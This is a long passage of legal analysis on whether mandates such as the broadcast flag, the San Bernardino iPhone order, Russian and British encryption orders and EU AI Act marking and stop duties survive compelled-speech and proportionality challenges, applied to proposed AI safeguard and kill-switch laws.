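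Two years later, Congress required makers of analog video recorders to build in copy control, as part of the copyright law that Eric Corley later challenged over his DVD program. The mandate, 17 U.S.C. 1201(k), was unusually specific because it named the technology, a particular signal that spoils illicit recordings and that the machines had to respond to. But Congress also restricted how film companies and broadcasters could use the signal, so that people could go on taping ordinary free television. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress stated that the ban on circumvention tools does not generally require manufacturers to design products that respond to any particular protection measure.

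The broadcast flag was a similar idea for digital television, but it came from an agency. The flag was a code in the broadcast signal that marked programs viewers should not redistribute over the internet. In 2003, the FCC ordered manufacturers to make any device that could receive digital broadcasts recognize and obey the flag, starting in July 2005. Libraries and consumer groups sued.

In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down two months before it was due to take effect. The FCC had no specific statute to rely on, so it invoked its general power over communication by wire and radio. The court held that this power covers the transmission and reception of a broadcast but not what a device does with the program afterward. It also noted that the FCC had never claimed such a power in its seven decades, and that Congress had passed a law when it wanted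 televisions to receive UHF channels. Since the FCC lacked authority, the court did not reach the challengers' other arguments.

No reported decision appears to have tested CALEA's capability requirement, the V-chip or the video recorder rule under the First Amendment. *Corley* upheld the ban on circumvention tools, a different part of the copyright law from the video recorder rule. The closest the Supreme Court came was *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), where it struck down a rule that in practice kept sexually explicit cable channels off the air during the day. The Court thought Congress could have relied on a less restrictive existing rule that made cable companies block a channel for any household that asked. This suggests that the justices would view a mandated filter favorably if the user controls it, but they were not reviewing a challenge to one.

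Manufacturers have complied with such mandates for years, which helps government lawyers argue that the mandates regulate products rather than speech. But compliance doesn't prove this, since manufacturers may have had commercial reasons not to sue. The required features also pass on, block or copy other people's programs, whereas a language model generates the words itself.

### Authority to regulate AI

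A federal agency that required AI safeguards under a general statute could lose in court, as the FCC did over the broadcast flag. A rule requiring phones and web browsers to detect watermarks in AI content would closely resemble the broadcast flag rule, since both rely on a mark in the content and require device makers to respond to it. A court could strike down such a rule without considering whether a watermark is speech.

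Courts may also read an agency's general powers more narrowly when a rule affects expression. In *Motion Picture Association of America v. FCC* (2002), the D.C. Circuit rejected a rule that made broadcasters add spoken descriptions of the action for blind viewers. Congress had told the FCC to write rules on captions but only to report on such descriptions. The judges thought a rule affecting program content needed clearer authority than the FCC's general powers, partly because of the First Amendment. A safeguard that makes an AI system refuse requests affects content more directly than a spoken description does.

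The All Writs Act gives judges no basis for setting a safety standard for AI models in general. In an individual investigation, though, an AI developer might have a weaker defense than Apple had. A company that runs its model on its own servers resembles New York Telephone, since a criminal who uses the model is using the company's equipment. An order to suspend an account would also require only what the company already does. But an order to retrain the model or build a new monitoring system would impose a much heavier burden than did the order against New York Telephone that the Supreme Court approved in 1977.

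Arguing that no statute authorizes a mandate does not work against a state legislature, and it may only delay a federal mandate, since Congress can pass the missing statute, as it would with the AI Kill Switch Act. Congress never restored the broadcast flag, but in 2010 it passed a law restoring the video description rules that the D.C. Circuit had struck down eight years earlier.

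## The San Bernardino iPhone and the claim that writing code is compelled speech

Thirteen days before Orenstein refused the Brooklyn application, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write new software, a much harder task than unlocking an old phone. Apple fought the order on constitutional and statutory grounds, and the briefs from February and March 2016 are probably still the most detailed argument about whether the US government can make a company write code.

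### What the order required

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and injured 22 at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino. Both died in a gunfight with police that day. The FBI found an iPhone 5c in a car Farook had used. It had a warrant to search the phone and the consent of the phone's owner, Farook's employer, the county health department. According to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), the last online backup dated from October 19, so the phone might hold six weeks of messages that existed nowhere else.

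Apple had no existing way to unlock this phone. Matsnev (2018) explains in *Code Speak*, a law review article about the case, that newer iPhones combine the owner's passcode with the key that encrypts the data, so a copy of the data can't be read without the passcode. A computer could quickly try all 10,000 possible four-digit passcodes. Apple therefore made the phone impose increasingly long delays after several wrong guesses, and let owners choose to have it erase its data after ten. The FBI could not replace these protections with its own software, because an iPhone runs only operating software with Apple's digital signature, which nobody can produce without Apple's secret key.

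Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the government's proposed order on February 16, the day prosecutors applied. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to help in three ways:

- bypass or disable the auto-erase function, whether or not Farook had turned it on
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically instead of typing them by hand
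- remove any delay between guesses beyond the one the hardware imposes

The hardware takes about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so a computer could try every four-digit passcode in under 15 minutes.

The order suggested that Apple write and sign a software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory, leave the stored data alone, and work only on the phone with that identifying number. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and let agents enter guesses remotely, or use a different method if the government agreed. It had to tell the government what the work would cost, and it had five business days to object.

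Apple named the software GovtOS and refused to write it. Its motion of February 25 called the software a back door too dangerous to build. BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016) reprints the motion's introduction. Most of the motion argued, as Apple had in Brooklyn, that the All Writs Act did not authorize such an order, and the constitutional arguments came at the end.

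### Slogans, fundraisers and source code

Apple relied on two Supreme Court cases (Fortune, 2016). In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Court held that a New Hampshire couple could cover the motto "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they collected went to charity.

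*Riley* was the more useful case for Apple because it involved compelled statements of fact rather than belief. The Court reasoned that making people say something they would have left out changes the content of their speech, so it treated the law as a regulation of content. Apple argued that code is speech, that the order would make it write code against its will, and that under *Riley* the order therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. It argued that the order would fail that test because the government could only speculate about what the phone contained. The Media Institute (2016), a free-speech group, supported Apple with the same argument and added that the power the FBI wanted would endanger the press.

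To show that code is expressive, Apple's engineer Erik Neuenschwander listed the choices that go into it, including the programming language, the structure of the data, the algorithms and the comments that explain what the code does. He concluded that there are many ways to write code for a given task. But activities that aren't speech, such as building a wall, also involve many choices. The court in *Corley* had protected code because programmers communicate through it, and Neuenschwander's list is better evidence that writing code takes skill than that programmers use it to communicate.

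Apple also claimed viewpoint discrimination, the kind of speech regulation that courts tolerate least. In a passage quoted by the Apple news site iClarified, the company said its iOS 8 code "announced the value it placed on data security" by omitting a back door, and that the government wanted code that would advance the opposite view. Apple cited its own privacy web pages as evidence of its public position. On one of those pages, Apple had told customers that, unlike its competitors, it could not bypass their passcodes. The government cited that page to argue that Apple's position was marketing.

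Apple's web page expressed a view on privacy, and the order left Apple free to keep expressing it, though the company would have had to correct the part about passcodes. It is harder to say whether the operating system expressed the same view, since few people would learn Apple's opinion on privacy from the software alone.

### The law schools' objection

In its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), the US Department of Justice answered the compelled-speech claim mainly by citing *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (*FAIR*, 2006). Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools did not admit military recruiters on the same terms as other employers. Law schools objected because the military excluded openly gay people. They said hosting its recruiters and sending emails to announce them forced the schools to help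 spread a message they rejected.

All eight justices who took part ruled against the schools. They held that Congress had regulated the schools' conduct and that any speech the law required was incidental. The Court compared the law to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which regulates conduct even though it requires an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

The government described GovtOS in the same terms. It argued that the order required Apple to remove barriers from one phone, which is conduct, and that writing code was incidental to that. Apple could choose any variable names and write any comments it liked, as long as the software worked.

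In its reply of March 15, Apple (2016) pointed out that *FAIR* concerned a condition on federal funding. That distinction doesn't help much, since the Court had said that Congress could have imposed the duty directly. A better distinction is that the law schools had to send emails for the military only if they sent them for other employers, whereas Apple had never written software like this for anyone.

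Apple also said the government had speech and conduct backwards, because the conduct, guessing the passcode, would be the FBI's, while Apple would write the code. This was the best point in its reply. An email about a recruiter's visit is a small part of hosting a recruiter, but writing code was nearly all the court ordered Apple to do.

Even so, the government probably had the better argument, because the order specified results. Apple could have complied without writing any code if it had found another way to switch off the delays and the government had agreed to it. By contrast, New Hampshire would have accepted only its motto, and North Carolina only its percentage. Apple warned that the government could next force an artist to paint a military recruitment poster, but the same test distinguishes that case, since a poster works only if people look at it and GovtOS would have worked without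 anyone reading its code. The Supreme Court's later decision for the wedding-website designer in *303 Creative* strengthens the artist's position but does little to change Apple's.

The government added that the legal system often makes people speak, most obviously as witnesses. It noted that Apple had itself asked a court in 2011 to make Samsung hand over source code in a lawsuit between the two companies. The analogy is limited because witnesses report what they already know and litigants hand over what they already have, while Apple would have had to create something new.

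Clayborn, Godoy and colleagues (2016), relatives of people killed in the attack, accepted in *Amicus Curiae Brief* that the order compelled speech but argued that it was commercial speech in the form of functional code, which the government may compel more easily. The commercial label fits poorly, since Apple was never going to sell GovtOS.

### Readers and signatures

The government's simplest argument was that GovtOS would have no audience, because Apple would develop it in secret and nobody outside the company would see the code. Two appeals courts had been less concerned about compelled speech that the public never receives, one in a case about an investment firm's reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the other in a case about a lawyer's tax forms.

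Apple replied that the First Amendment protects speech even when it has no audience. It cited *Spence v. Washington* (1974), in which the Supreme Court protected a student who displayed an upside-down American flag, although the record did not show that any member of the public had seen it. But the student had taped a peace symbol to the flag and hung it out of his window, so he plainly wanted people to see it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Apple, gave a better example. The Supreme Court has struck down loyalty oaths for people seeking government benefits, even though only the government sees the oath.

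Swearing an oath differs from writing code because the person swearing it professes a belief. Still, the government's argument is weaker now than it was in 2016, at least in California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a state law compelled speech by making online businesses write reports on the risks their products posed to children, even though the reports would be confidential. An order to write GovtOS therefore isn't exempt from the First Amendment just because few people would read the code. The government would have to argue instead that the code carries no message, unlike the California reports, which consisted of opinions in prose.

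The order required Apple to digitally sign the software as well as write it, which made Apple's case more like the oath cases. EFF argued that the signature conveys Apple's endorsement. By signing, Apple affirms that the code came from the company, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it is safe to run. EFF compared the order to making a food company add an ingredient it considers unsafe and then print its seal of quality on the package.

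The signature does look more like a statement than the code does, but its only reader is the phone, which checks it before starting the software. The government wanted the signature because the phone would not start the software otherwise, not because of its message, as EFF claimed. No customer would ever have seen Apple's signature on GovtOS, whereas a seal of quality is meant for shoppers to read. Anyone who heard about the signature would have learned from news reports that a court had compelled it. *FAIR* makes a similar point, that the public can tell what a school sponsors from what the law requires it to permit. EFF answered that the chance to disavow a compelled statement doesn't make the compulsion lawful. That is right as a matter of precedent, but it applies only if the signature is a statement.

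### The burden in person-weeks

Burden was one of the factors a judge had to weigh under the All Writs Act, so the parties also argued about how much work GovtOS would take. Apple, which had more than 100,000 employees, estimated that six to ten of them would need two to four weeks. That is at most 40 person-weeks, less than one employee's working year. If each person cost $10,000 a week, which is a generous guess, the work would have cost at most $400,000. Apple's annual revenue was more than $200 billion, so it took in that much roughly every minute. The government also offered to pay reasonable costs.

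The closest precedent was *Mountain Bell* (1980), a Ninth Circuit decision that, unlike Orenstein's ruling, bound Judge Pym. The FBI and other agencies wanted help tracing calls, and a judge ordered the telephone company to program its twelve switching computers to trap incoming calls to a particular number. The company complained that the work drained its staff and equipment and raised the risk of malfunctions, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the order. The government told Pym that this decision disproved Apple's claim that no court had ever used the Act to make a company write code.

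Apple answered that "programmed" meant something different in 1980. In *Mountain Bell*, a technician typed instructions on a teletypewriter, and in a similar case in Pennsylvania a year earlier the task took less than a minute. The telephone companies already used call tracing to find faults and identify nuisance callers. The Ninth Circuit had also called its holding narrow and warned against reading it as permission to impose duties on private companies wholesale. The government said that somebody must have spent much longer developing the tracing programs. That is probably true, but the companies had developed them for their own purposes. *Mountain Bell* supports an order to use an existing program, but Apple was right that it has little bearing on an order to create one.

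The government's other example did involve new code. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2006), a judge enforcing a civil subpoena thought compensation could make up for up to eight days of an engineer's time writing code to extract search data. Apple's estimate came to 60 to 200 working days, about 8 to 25 times as many. Also, Google could get the data from its existing systems.

Apple's larger argument was that the court should consider more than the labor required for one phone. The Manhattan district attorney had said he had 155 to 160 devices he wanted opened, and officials in Sacramento had well over 100. The FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress that the bureau would "of course" go back to the courts for similar orders. MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) reports that Apple expected to need full-time staff in what it called a new "hacking" department.

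The size of this burden depends on whether Apple would destroy or keep GovtOS after each use. If Apple destroyed it, rebuilding it for 255 phones, the lowest total that the two offices' figures allow, would take between 3,060 and 10,200 person-weeks, or about 60 to 200 engineers working for a year. If Apple kept it, adapting it to another phone of the same model would take only minutes, according to Neuenschwander, but Apple would have to guard a tool that could open any such phone. Apple could therefore limit either the labor or the danger, but not both, and the government's figure of ten people for four weeks left out this tradeoff.

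The parties disagreed about how great the danger was. The government said GovtOS would run only on Farook's phone, because Apple would build in the phone's identifying number and changing that number would invalidate Apple's signature. This is a good answer to the fear that a thief might steal the file, but a weaker one to the fear that someone inside Apple might misuse the signing process, or that Apple would have to sign new versions every week, each adding a chance for something to go wrong.

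The government argued that courts count only the burden of the order in front of them. In *New York Telephone*, the Supreme Court had recognized that the company would face more such orders, but it weighed only the burden of the one under review. Apple replied that in *Mountain Bell* the Ninth Circuit had considered the risk of malfunction from one trace together with other court-ordered traces. That passage is about technical strain on a shared system, which is closer to Apple's security argument than to its complaint about staff. A judge could have accepted the security risk as a burden and still found the staff time trivial.

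### Conscription and *Lochner*

Apple's last argument relied on substantive due process, which forbids arbitrary government action even when the procedure is fair. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *DOJ's Clear Threat to Go After Apple's Source Code* (2016), Apple argued that the order would be an "arbitrary deprivation" of its liberty because it would conscript a company barely connected to the crime to do burdensome work that no statute authorized and that violated its principles.

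The government called it "ludicrous" to describe its actions as arbitrary, and asked whether Apple wanted a "*Lochner*-style holding." In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with the freedom to make contracts. Courts used similar reasoning to overturn economic regulation for about thirty years, until the Supreme Court abandoned the approach in 1937. Lawyers now commonly compare an argument to *Lochner* to say that it would let judges veto laws they dislike.

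Apple said it was objecting to the government sending individual citizens into a secure facility for weeks to write code that offended them, not defending a right to market its products. It cited *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the same-sex marriage decision, on personal autonomy. But the order applied to Apple, not its engineers, and an engineer who objected could have refused the assignment, at worst by resigning. A corporation can't easily claim its employees' moral objections as its own, and *Obergefell* dealt with a very different subject from software.

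The February paragraph is stronger where it says that no statute authorized the work. But if that was true, Apple would win on the statute, and a judge would not rule on due process. If it was false, the order would be much less arbitrary, because Congress would have permitted it and a judge would have weighed the burden on Apple.

i2Coalition's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2016), from an internet-infrastructure trade group supporting Apple, also raised a procedural objection that judges were issuing these orders after hearing only from the government. That complaint had more substance than Apple's, because Pym signed the order within a day of the request. It was also easier to fix, since Apple could object before it had to do any work and had weeks to brief the dispute.

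### An ending without a ruling

Pym had scheduled a hearing for March 22. The day before, the government asked to postpone it because someone had shown the FBI another possible way into the phone. After the method worked, the US District Court for the Central District of California issued its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) on March 29, withdrawing the original order and denying both sides' motions as moot. The FBI never named the party that helped it. News outlets reported a price of around $1 million, more than twice the generous estimate of what GovtOS would have cost.

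In February, the government had told Pym that neither it nor Apple knew of a way to reach the data without Apple's help. Six weeks later it had the data without that help. The government would have had trouble explaining this if Apple had persuaded the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that nothing less restrictive would serve its purpose. It matters less under *FAIR*, which required the government to show only that the order promoted a substantial interest that it would otherwise achieve less effectively.

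No court appears to have decided since then whether an order to write code compels speech. Matsnev argues that courts should avoid the question, as Orenstein did in Brooklyn, by reading the All Writs Act to exclude orders to write code and leaving Congress to balance privacy and policing. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on gun files concerned a ban on distributing code, not an order to write it. NetChoice (2025), a technology trade group, revived the compelled speech argument in a June 2025 brief supporting Apple in its App Store dispute with Epic Games. The dispute was over the terms on which apps may send customers elsewhere to pay, so it concerned Apple's rules and screens more than its code.

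### The same arguments against an AI safeguard law

Apple had said that elected representatives should settle the encryption question. By that argument, Congress or a state could properly pass a law requiring AI developers to add a particular safeguard. But Apple also argued that ordering it to write code was unconstitutional compelled speech, and the government pointed out that this argument would have restricted Congress too.

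The burden argument loses most of its force against a statute. Under the All Writs Act, judges weigh the burden on the company because no legislature has done so. Legislators may impose burdens far larger than 40 person-weeks of work, and they can weigh them in advance, as the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act did with its $500 million revenue threshold. For a company at that threshold, a $400,000 control would cost less than a tenth of one percent of a year's revenue from the covered systems. In a First Amendment case, a judge would still consider burden, but on speech rather than on the company's finances, by asking whether the law restricts more speech than necessary.

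Apple's complaint that one order would lead to hundreds also doesn't work against a statute, which openly applies to everyone. Most of the due process claim fails too. A developer can't say that no law authorized the duty, or that it is only remotely connected to a problem with its own product. Its remaining argument would be that the safeguard offends its principles, and courts have rejected that kind of argument against economic regulation since 1937.

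AI developers would have a weaker claim than Apple had that writing code is speech, as long as the law lets them choose their own methods. In 2016, readers asked EFF, which supported Apple, whether its argument would also invalidate car-safety rules. EFF pointed to the high center brake light required on US cars since the 1980s. It thought a test milder than strict scrutiny would arguably apply, because regulators care about whether drivers can see the light, not about the car's expressive design. It added that even under strict scrutiny, the government might be able to justify a specific safety design, particularly as part of a comprehensive set of rules. A requirement that developers be able to shut down their models looks much like the brake-light rule, and EFF's concessions are useful to government lawyers because they come from Apple's side.

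The government could argue that nobody would read GovtOS, and a state could argue the same about the code behind a shutdown control. A state could not argue this about a safeguard that changes a chatbot's answers, because millions of people read them. If the law dictates what those answers must contain, the developer can base its claim on the answers themselves and no longer needs to prove that code is speech. A law that prescribes a sentence for a chatbot to display would be much closer to *Riley* than the San Bernardino order was.

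Apple's argument that signing code is a compelled endorsement could be stronger against some AI mandates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers doesn't sign software for a customer's device, so the argument would rarely apply literally. But a legislature might require a company to certify publicly that its model is safe or its safeguards are adequate. People would read and believe that certificate, whereas only a phone would check Apple's signature. A company forced to publish such a certificate against its own judgment would therefore have a stronger claim of compelled endorsement than Apple did.

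Apple's security warning still applies to shutdown controls that someone outside the company can trigger. Like GovtOS, such a control would be a powerful tool that attackers would want, and each additional person with access would make it harder to protect. The Constitution doesn't guarantee a company a secure product, but in a speech case a developer could cite the risk to argue that the law is badly tailored and that a control operated only by its own staff would work as well. The FBI's experience would support that argument, since the government swore that it needed Apple's help and then found that it didn't.

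## Encryption orders in Britain and Russia and the test of proportionality

In the San Bernardino case, the risk to the security of other people's iPhones counted mainly as a burden on Apple. A European court would have treated it as a matter of those people's own rights, and they could have sued over it themselves. The court would have applied a proportionality test, under which an interference with a right must be lawful, pursue a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary.

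### One test for most rights

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries including the UK, protects privacy (Article 8) and freedom of expression (Article 10). Governments may restrict both rights, but the restriction must have a basis in domestic law that is clear enough for people to foresee its effects. It must pursue an aim that the Convention lists, such as national security or preventing crime. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society," which in practice means proportionate. The court in Strasbourg that enforces the treaty gives governments some latitude on this last point, known as the margin of appreciation.

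Under *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013), British courts assess necessity by asking whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the harm to people's rights outweighs the likely benefit.

Strict scrutiny in the United States includes tougher versions of the first three parts of the proportionality test but has no clear counterpart to the last, which weighs a measure's harm against its benefits. A law can therefore survive strict scrutiny despite doing a lot of damage, whereas a European judge can accept that nothing milder would work and still strike the measure down because the damage is too great.

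Whether a mandate counts as compelled speech or product regulation often decides an American case but matters less in Europe. European governments have to justify most serious burdens on a company, particularly under EU law, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. They rarely face a test as hard as strict scrutiny, but the results are harder to predict because they depend on how judges weigh the facts of each case.

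### Telegram's secret chats

Russian law requires messaging services on an official register to store the content of every message for six months and data about every message for a year. The services must give this material to the security agencies on request, along with whatever the agencies need to decrypt it.

Russia put the messaging app Telegram on the register in June 2017. Two weeks later the FSB, the domestic security service, demanded encryption keys and other data for six phone numbers whose users it suspected of terrorism-related activity. It cited six court decisions, so it apparently had judicial approval to pursue particular suspects, as the FBI did in San Bernardino. But the six users had switched on "secret chats," which use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without creating a back door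 that would weaken encryption for all its users. A Moscow court fined the company, and another ordered Russian networks to block the app.

Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user from Barnaul, and 34 other people challenged the FSB's order. Russian courts dismissed the case on the ground that the order did not affect the challengers' rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Podchasov was affected, because Telegram had said that any method of decrypting secret chats would affect every user and the Russian government offered nothing to rebut this.

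The court also accepted that Russia was pursuing legitimate aims, including the prevention of terrorism, but the law failed because it was not necessary in a democratic society. The duty to store messages covered everyone, including people not suspected of anything. The security services had direct remote access to the stored data, which let them skip the court authorization that Russian law required.

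The judges then considered the duty to decrypt, noting that encryption protects privacy and free expression and helps people guard against hacking and identity theft. A back door apparently could not be limited to suspects, would make routine surveillance of everyone technically possible, and might also help criminals. The judges accepted that criminals use encryption, but pointed to calls from Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency for investigative methods that leave it intact. They concluded that the duty was disproportionate because it risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for all users.

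Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) somewhat overstates the judgment in reading it as making clear that a government can never justify weakening everyone's encryption. The court described the technical facts with words like "apparently" and "allegedly," and accepted them in a case where the government had not contested them. A government with good evidence that it could access suspects' messages without exposing anyone else might get a different ruling. The court also declined to examine Telegram's default "cloud chats," which do not use end-to-end encryption.

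Telegram was not a party to Podchasov's case, and the court did not consider whether the order compelled the company to speak. It could have considered that claim in a suit by Telegram, because it has held since *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990) that Article 10 protects companies. It has been more cautious about a right to stay silent, which it merely declined to rule out in *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012). Podchasov's privacy claim did not raise these questions, because a user can complain that a change to the code exposes his messages without showing that code is speech.

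Users of an AI system could make the same kind of claim. If a government required a chatbot company to scan private conversations for signs of suicidal intent, for example, the scanning would interfere with the privacy of everyone who used the chatbot. A European court would ask whether a less intrusive safeguard would protect people equally well.

Podchasov won a declaration that Russia had violated his rights, but no money. Russia had stopped being a party to the Convention in September 2022, so the ruling matters mainly for the countries that are still parties.

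### Britain's notices to Apple

Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the UK's Home Secretary to give a communications company a "technical capability notice," which requires the company to build or keep the ability to help when officials later present a warrant. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself. Unlike CALEA, the Act has no blanket exemption for companies that do not hold the keys, although the notice to Apple reportedly required it to remove protection only where this was "reasonably practicable."

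Under the Act, the Home Secretary may give a company a notice only after concluding that it is necessary and proportionate, taking into account its cost, its technical feasibility and the number of users it would affect. A senior judge must also approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

Apple received its first notice in January 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered iCloud users worldwide. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so that Apple cannot read what they store in iCloud. The *Washington Post* revealed the notice, and in February Apple withdrew the setting from Britain.

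Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by removing an end-to-end encryption setting in Britain. That is probably right for British users, since Apple holds keys to data that end-to-end encryption does not cover. Removing the setting in Britain would not have given British officials the data of people elsewhere who kept it on. Apple could meet the demand in Britain by removing a feature instead of writing a back door, an option it did not have under the San Bernardino order.

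Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance powers. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate claim that the campaign group brought with the rights group Liberty and two other claimants. The US government objected that the notice reached Americans' data. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Home Office reportedly issued a new notice in September covering only British users, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October because circumstances had changed. Apple filed a claim against the new notice in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*.

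Both claims are pending, and the tribunal has so far ruled mostly on secrecy. In April 2025 it refused to hide that Apple had sued. On November 19, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) also confirmed that Apple had received a notice, which the Home Office had argued would damage national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges found ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorized newspaper briefings about the notice. The judges also observed that anyone could learn of the notice by asking Google's chatbot. They have yet to decide how much of its content to publish.

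The secrecy also limited what Apple could tell the US government. Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the attorney general and the vice president but had barred it from discussing the details with Congress. A US government order that restricted Apple's speech this way would raise its own First Amendment problem, regardless of what Apple was required to build.

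### What the tribunal will have to decide

The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the judges think they can hear the first two entirely in public. These are whether the power extends to interception outside the UK, and whether the Home Secretary can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. Both concern the reach of the statute, so Apple could win without a ruling on proportionality, much as it won in Brooklyn without a ruling on free speech. But Parliament, unlike Congress, passed a law about removing encryption, so Apple has to argue about the limits of that law.

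If the tribunal considers proportionality, the government will probably argue that its powers differ from Russia's. A spokesperson told Martin that the powers have strict safeguards and that the government "never has direct access" to a company's systems. The spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has used to help the police for years, and compared a warrant for online data with a judge's permission to search a criminal's home, parcel or car.

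The comparison with a house search works for the warrant but much less well for the notice, because a judge who authorizes a search of one house doesn't tell builders what locks they may sell to everyone else. Britain's safeguards distinguish it from Russia on access to stored data, but they don't resolve the objection to decryption in *Podchasov* that weakening the system exposes people whom nobody suspects, however carefully a judge approves each search.

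The government's better argument is that the two services differ. Telegram would have had to break the encryption on chats that it had promised nobody else could read. Apple could stop offering the setting, and its British customers could then decide whether to keep their data in iCloud. A tribunal might see this as a smaller interference, although it still deprives millions of people of a protection that Apple offers elsewhere. British courts must take Strasbourg judgments into account but need not follow them. They also cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so if Apple won on proportionality, the notice would probably be canceled but the government could still issue new ones.

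### The EU's marking and stop duties

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2025, adds safeguards rather than removing them. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The European Commission's guidance excludes some outputs, including source code. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to bring a system to a safe halt through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

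The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and changed several start dates. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Marking, for systems first sold from August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking, for systems already on the market | December 2, 2026 |
| Stop control, for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | December 2, 2027 |
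| Stop control, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The stop duty is narrower than the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. It depends on what a system is for, so it does not cover a general chatbot unless the provider offers the chatbot for a high-risk use. The person who stops the system would normally work for the business using it, whereas the Act would let the US government order a shutdown.

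A developer could challenge either duty under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU lawmakers. Article 11 protects expression, Article 16 the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 property. A limit on any of these rights must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be proportionate.

Article 16 is the easiest to invoke, because a duty to build something interferes with how a company runs its business whether or not the thing is expressive. In *Scarlet Extended v. SABAM* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice relied on it in holding that judges could not order an internet provider to install a permanent filter, at its own expense, to check all its customers' traffic for pirated files. Three years later, in *UPC Telekabel Wien*, the court accepted an order to block a single piracy site, partly because the provider could choose its method and avoid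 liability by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures.

The AI Act's duties look more like the second order. According to AI News, the marking must be effective "as far as this is technically feasible," taking cost into account, and routine assistive editing is exempt. The European Commission's *Article 14* describes oversight measures that vary with a system's risks, autonomy and context. A developer would struggle to show that such flexible duties go further than necessary.

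An Article 11 claim would be strongest against text marking, because some watermarks influence which words a model chooses. A developer could argue that the law alters its model's expression. That argument depends on the watermark making a noticeable difference, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that experts reject claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. An Article 17 claim would be weak, because neither duty takes a model away from its owner.

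The lawmakers have already defended a stricter rule. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Providers of general image generators can comply by taking "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent such output, which may include training the model to refuse. In the preamble, the lawmakers concede that the bans interfere with Articles 11 and 16, but argue that they are proportionate because they cover only realistic depictions and require only reasonable safeguards. The preamble doesn't bind the court, but the EU's lawyers can cite it as the drafters' reasoning at the time.

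Apple has already lost a challenge to a comparable duty under a different EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to make their products work with competitors' products. The News International reported the ruling on July 8 in *Apple loses legal challenge against EU Big Tech rules* (2026) and noted that Apple could appeal to the EU's highest court. Budington (2026), in *European Court*, welcomed the result on behalf of EFF, which had sided with Apple in 2016.

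A company that wants an EU court to annul a regulation must usually sue within about two months of its publication and show that the law singles it out. That deadline passed in 2024 for the original AI Act. A developer can still challenge the Act under the Charter in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice, or in an appeal against a fine. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the fine for failing to mark AI output can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

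## xAI's challenge to California's training-data disclosure law

In *X.AI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's company xAI is suing to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, a 2024 law that requires AI developers to describe their training data. xAI argues that the law compels its speech, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague to follow. It cannot argue that the law forces it to write code, because the law does not require changes to the model. A trial judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and a federal appeals court heard the case in November.

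### The duty to publish a summary

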